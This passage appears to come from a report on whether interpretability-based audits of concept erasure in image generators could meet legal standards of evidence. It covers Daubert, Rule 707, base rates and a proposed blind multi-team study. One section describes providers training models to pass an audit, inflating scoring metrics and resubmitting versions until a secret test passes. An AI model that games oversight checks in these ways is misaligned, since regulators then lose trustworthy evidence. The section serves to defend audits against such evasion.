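The finding is already useful as a lead. The regulator can follow it up with document requests or direct tests, and a false lead wastes only staff time.

In a compliance file, a provider's claim has to be specific enough to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that an organisation making a claim about its AI agents should state in advance the rule involved, the cases covered, the evidence that could confirm or refute the claim, who records that evidence, and how the result will be judged. The same approach would suit claims about erasure. "We have removed nudity" is too vague to check. The provider could instead identify the weights by their hash, name the sampler and the detector, and agree that the edit has failed if more than 30 of 3,000 half-finished pictures show nudity once completed.

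Such a file goes out of date when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits of language models, points out that an audit shows only that one model met a rule on one date, even though the rule applies to a whole class of models. It proposes testing a property across all of a provider's successive models. A provider of image generators could run the same erasure test on every release and report all the results.

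To impose a fine, an authority has to prove the breach. The EU ban makes the lack of adequate safeguards part of the breach, so the authority will presumably have to prove that too. In competition cases, EU courts give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt. But an authority may infer from a lack of test results that the safeguards don't work, so a provider would be unwise to stay silent. In the UK, Ofcom needs reasonable grounds for believing that a company broke a duty to issue a provisional notice, but must be satisfied that the breach happened before making a final decision.

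German civil judges have to be convinced of a fact, which is a stricter test than "more likely than not". GEMA met that test in Munich using ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In an English criminal trial over a tool for making child abuse images, the prosecution would have to prove that somebody made or adapted the tool for that use. A defendant who claims not to have known what the tool was has to prove that they didn't know, normally on the balance of probabilities.

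### How courts screen experts and machines

US judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to consider the known or potential error rate of the expert's method, the standards that control its use, whether it is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 also requires the testimony to rest on enough facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

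The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had let juries decide whether experts met these requirements. A 2023 amendment therefore requires the party offering the expert to show the judge that the expert more likely than not meets them. This threshold applies only to admitting the testimony, so a prosecutor who meets it must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt with all the evidence.

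*Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) warns that many AI tools can fail to meet the *Daubert* standard without thorough independent validation. Courts often don't know how good a vendor's test data was, and trade secrecy can restrict peer review.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, applies to an interpretability researcher who testifies about a network. It doesn't clearly apply to a technician who runs an audit program and reports its answer without understanding how the program works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, describes a similar gap in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), where he says that no US evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

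The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee did not advance this version, and according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it also decided in June to take no action for now.

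Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were moving slowly toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The draft still indicates what US judges might ask. Its explanatory note suggests checking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether others can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system works, validation studies showing a low error rate may compensate for the lack of an explanation.

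The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* require expert opinion to be "sufficiently reliable to be admitted". Courts may consider factors such as the quality of the data, the validity of the method, the safety of any inference, and the margin of uncertainty. *Explaining and trusting expert evidence* found little case law on how to interpret an earlier version of the directions. Civil courts instead allow expert evidence only as far as the case reasonably requires it, and the judge then decides how much weight it deserves.

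English criminal courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on this presumption after the Post Office scandal, in which courts relied on figures from the faulty Horizon accounting system to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices. The government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which kept the defendants from challenging Horizon effectively. It also said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. If a provider's engineers run a probe on their own computers, a court should likewise ask for the failed runs as well as the successful ones.

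EU courts have no equivalent of *Daubert*. In *Dalmine* (2004), a steel-tube cartel case, what is now the General Court held that judges assess evidence freely and that the only relevant criterion is its reliability. The Commission could therefore rely on a new kind of internal test without first showing that scientists generally accept it. The company could challenge the test's reliability on any ground, so the *Daubert* questions would probably come up anyway. National authorities that impose fines follow national procedures.

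### Feature analysis under the Daubert factors

Testability is the easiest factor for feature analysis to satisfy, provided that the inspector makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, an inspector could predict that activating a certain feature will produce nudity for at least 160 of 200 new prompts, and that activating a random direction of the same size will do so for fewer than ten. A map of where a feature responds is not testable until someone states what result would count against it.

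In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current claims fall short. Altering a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. To illustrate another problem, Lee and colleagues describe a translation system trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Nobody can tell whether a neuron in this system responds to "doctor" or to "man" without testing a sentence in which the two differ. Similarly, an inspector whose only examples of nudity are photographs of women at the beach could mistake a feature that responds to women or beaches for one that responds to nudity. The inspector should also test images of clothed women at the beach and naked men indoors.

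Claims that a concept is absent are much harder to test than claims that it is present, because a failed search may only mean that the inspector looked in the wrong place.

Feature analysis does worst on the known error rate. Experiments on image generators mostly report how well a feature works in the model where the researchers found it. A court would want to know how often the whole procedure gives the wrong answer on a model the inspector has never seen. The screens for add-ons come closest, because their developers measured them on many separate files, but one of the best scores was for apparent age, used as a lawful stand-in for illegal content. Mansi and colleagues' certificates include the classifiers' error rates, but they put an upper limit on leakage near certain prompts and don't measure how often an inspector is wrong.

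There are no agreed standards for feature analysis either, and this affects results. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would reach the same conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. The tool looks for a circuit, a set of connections inside the network that is supposed to explain a behaviour. Mahale varied seven settings, using only values from published software, and used a fixed program to convert each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file under the AI Act.

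The disagreement between analyses is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that led to statement $c$. If six of ten analysts attribute a behaviour to the early layers and four to the late layers, $F=1-(30+12)/90=0.53$, so two analysts picked at random disagree 53% of the time. Mahale's rule is that a provider should file a statement only if the most common answer has a share of at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated disagreement. With $\alpha=0.2$, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree.

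In the experiment, 7,561 analyses produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, with only 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour in the early layers, while the second most common, with 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Using the same scoring metric for every analysis reduced disagreement to 59.4%. Even when Mahale left circuit size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. The circuits were still more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the tool does find something real.

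The experiment tested one small language model on one task, and the statements were about where in the network a behaviour arises. Regulators of image generators would more often ask whether a network can draw something, and analysts may agree more often on that. The way analysts replaced the connections they switched off had the largest effect on circuit size, but the scoring metric had the largest effect on the statement. A standards body that judged settings by their effect on circuit size could therefore standardise the wrong one, and should concentrate instead on the settings that change the conclusion.

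English criminal procedure has a partial remedy for selective reporting. A party that introduces expert evidence must disclose anything it knows that might reasonably undermine the expert's reliability. If an inspector tried 12 settings and only three supported the conclusion, this rule would seem to cover the other nine.

The record on peer review and publication is better. Researchers publish their methods in detail, often with code, and others check them. For example, Cassano and colleagues found that SAeUron's object removal visibly damaged many pictures, which is the kind of correction this factor is meant to encourage. Some errors survive publication, such as the contradictory definitions of the Concept Retrieval Score. A regulator that bought a commercial tool with secret methods would lose most of this benefit.

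General acceptance depends on what the inspector claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that interpretability methods differ in the evidence they provide and the strength of the claims they support. Most researchers would agree that a linear probe can show that activations contain certain information, and that an intervention is better evidence than a correlation. No method is generally accepted as proof that a network lacks a concept. Mahale cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct.

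### What a flag is worth

Even a court that knew a test's error rates could misread its result by overlooking how common violations are. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, ten break a rule. A test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so about a third of the models it flags have broken no rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
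| Not flagged | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models break a rule, and a test flags 90 of them along with 5% of the 900 compliant models. The test then flags 135 models, of which 45 are compliant, so a flag is right only two times in three. Among the 865 models that aren't flagged, about 1.2% break the rule.

The same result follows from multiplying odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of violators flagged}}{\text{share of compliant models flagged}}=\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}=2$$

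Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of two thirds. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it multiplies the odds by another 18, to 36 to 1. A model that both tests flag then has a 97.3% probability of breaking the rule. But requiring both flags would let about two of the ten violators escape, because both tests would flag only 8.1 of them on average.

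Real tests may share mistakes. For example, two probes trained on the same badly labelled pictures could both confuse bare skin with nudity. If the second test wrongly flags half of the compliant models that the first wrongly flagged, instead of 5%, both tests flag 8.1 violators and 2.25 compliant models, so a double flag is right only 78% of the time. A better second test would use a different kind of evidence, such as lawful test pictures from the model or the provider's training records.

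The share of tested models that break the rule matters just as much. If only one model in 100 breaks it, a single flag is correct about 15% of the time. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct if a regulator tests only the models behind serious complaints than if it screens every model on a hosting site.

A single flag in the first example would be an excellent lead. It also seems to meet the civil standard, since a two-thirds probability is more than half. But the 10% starting share describes models in general, and the provider could reasonably argue that its own model is different. Courts don't set a percentage for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but even with two independent flags, one accusation in 37 would be false, so a prosecutor would want other evidence, such as messages in which the defendant discusses adapting the model.

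### Providers that train against the audit

These calculations assume that a test's error rates stay the same after providers learn how it works. But a provider can train its model to pass, as Deng and colleagues did with AVCE. They chose to "design erasure around the audit rather than around the attack surface". The last stage of training compares the edited model's noise estimates with those from a version with its original cross-attention weights restored. This comparison helps identify what each part of the edit contributes, and using it in training may well remove more of the concept, but it also makes the audit less independent.

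Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all erasure claims are true, and that an audit passes 90% of the models that have lost the concept and 10% of those that have kept it. Then 90% of the claims that pass are true. Now suppose that providers train against the audit, and the pass rate for models that have kept the concept rises to 60%. Every published score may look better, but only 60% of the claims that pass are now true.

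The statements in a compliance file can also be vulnerable to manipulation. According to earlier research that Mahale cites, someone can inflate two of the four scoring metrics used in Mahale's experiment without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

A regulator can respond by holding back some of its tests. It could publish the general method, so that providers know what they have to achieve, but keep the test pictures, the exact steps and the choice of layers secret. It should also hold back at least one different kind of test. For a model trained against partial diffusion, that could be harmless further training followed by ordinary prompts. To prove that it didn't choose the test after seeing the result, the regulator could record a hash of the test files before the provider submits its model.

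A secret test becomes less reliable each time a provider retakes it. If a model that has kept the concept has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a provider that submits 20 slightly different versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass ($1-0.95^{20}$). The regulator should limit the number of submissions, count all of them in the final report, and tell the provider no more than it needs to know about each failure.

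A regulator that used a held-back test as evidence for a penalty would have to disclose the test and prepare a new one. A company facing a fine has a right to see and answer the evidence against it, and the draft note on Rule 707 would have US courts consider whether the opposing side received enough information about how a process works.

### Ear prints and bullet lead

Courts have accepted technical evidence before anyone had measured how often it was wrong. In *R v Dallagher*, an English jury convicted a man of murder partly because experts matched his ear to prints at the scene. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2002 and ordered a retrial. According to the Open University, DNA evidence then exonerated him, and the prosecution offered no evidence. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, strongly criticised the English approach to such evidence in 2011, and the Open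 University says that directions from 2023 now effectively require courts to assess its reliability.

For decades, FBI chemists analyzed bullet lead by comparing trace elements in bullets from crime scenes with those in a suspect's ammunition. Some told juries that matching bullets came from the same box. In 2004, the US National Research Council found that the chemists measured the elements well but that the data didn't support such claims, because a single batch of lead could yield a huge number of matching bullets. The FBI stopped using the method in 2005.

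Feature analysis could fail in the same way. An inspector may measure very accurately that a direction in the activations distinguishes naked bodies from clothed ones. But the claim that matters in a case is that the provider failed to erase nudity, and its reliability depends on how often the same measurement would appear in a model that can't generate nudity. Researchers can estimate that rate by building models whose abilities they already know, much as they could have collected more ammunition and counted the accidental matches in bullet lead.

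### A blind study by several teams

An organiser with no stake in the result could repeat the planted-toy trial described earlier on a larger scale, using 120 versions of one image generator small enough to train with little compute. The organiser would train 60 versions on pictures of an invented toy, half of them throughout training and half only at the end. In 20 of these 60, the organiser would also disable the toy's name, so that an ordinary prompt fails even though the network can still draw the toy. The other 60 would be trained without the toy, but the organiser would add a different toy to some of them in the same way, so that teams could not recognise the groups by other traces of training.

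Six teams would receive the models under code numbers and work separately. Each would choose its settings and decision rule before opening the first file. For every model, a team would answer "present", "absent" or "inconclusive" and state its confidence. The organiser should report inconclusive answers separately from right and wrong ones, because a team could otherwise appear never to make a mistake by answering "inconclusive" whenever a model is difficult.

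If a team raised no false alarms on the 60 models without the toy, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such models. Combining the six teams' results would not help much, because testing the same 60 models six times is not equivalent to testing 360 different models. The organiser could still use the teams' answers to calculate how often two teams disagree, using Mahale's formula.

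The study should test models edited by real erasure methods separately, because nobody knows in advance whether those erasures have worked. The organiser can't mark the teams' answers on these models right or wrong, but can see whether the teams agree. Some of the models should come from a method trained against a published audit. Half of the teams should examine them with that audit, and the other half with a test that the method's developers have never seen.

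A study of this kind has already measured the error rates of fingerprint examiners. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different fingers and missed 7.5% of the true matches. Lawyers can still argue about whether these rates apply to a particular case, but feature analysis doesn't yet have comparable error rates.

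A good result would meet many of the criteria in the draft note on Rule 707, including independent evaluation and a low measured error rate. But an expert who passed the test on invented toys in a small diffusion model could not assume the same error rate for nudity in an autoregressive model with a hundred times as many weights. The organiser would have to repeat the study with other model designs and with harmless concepts as broad as nudity, such as clothing or old age.
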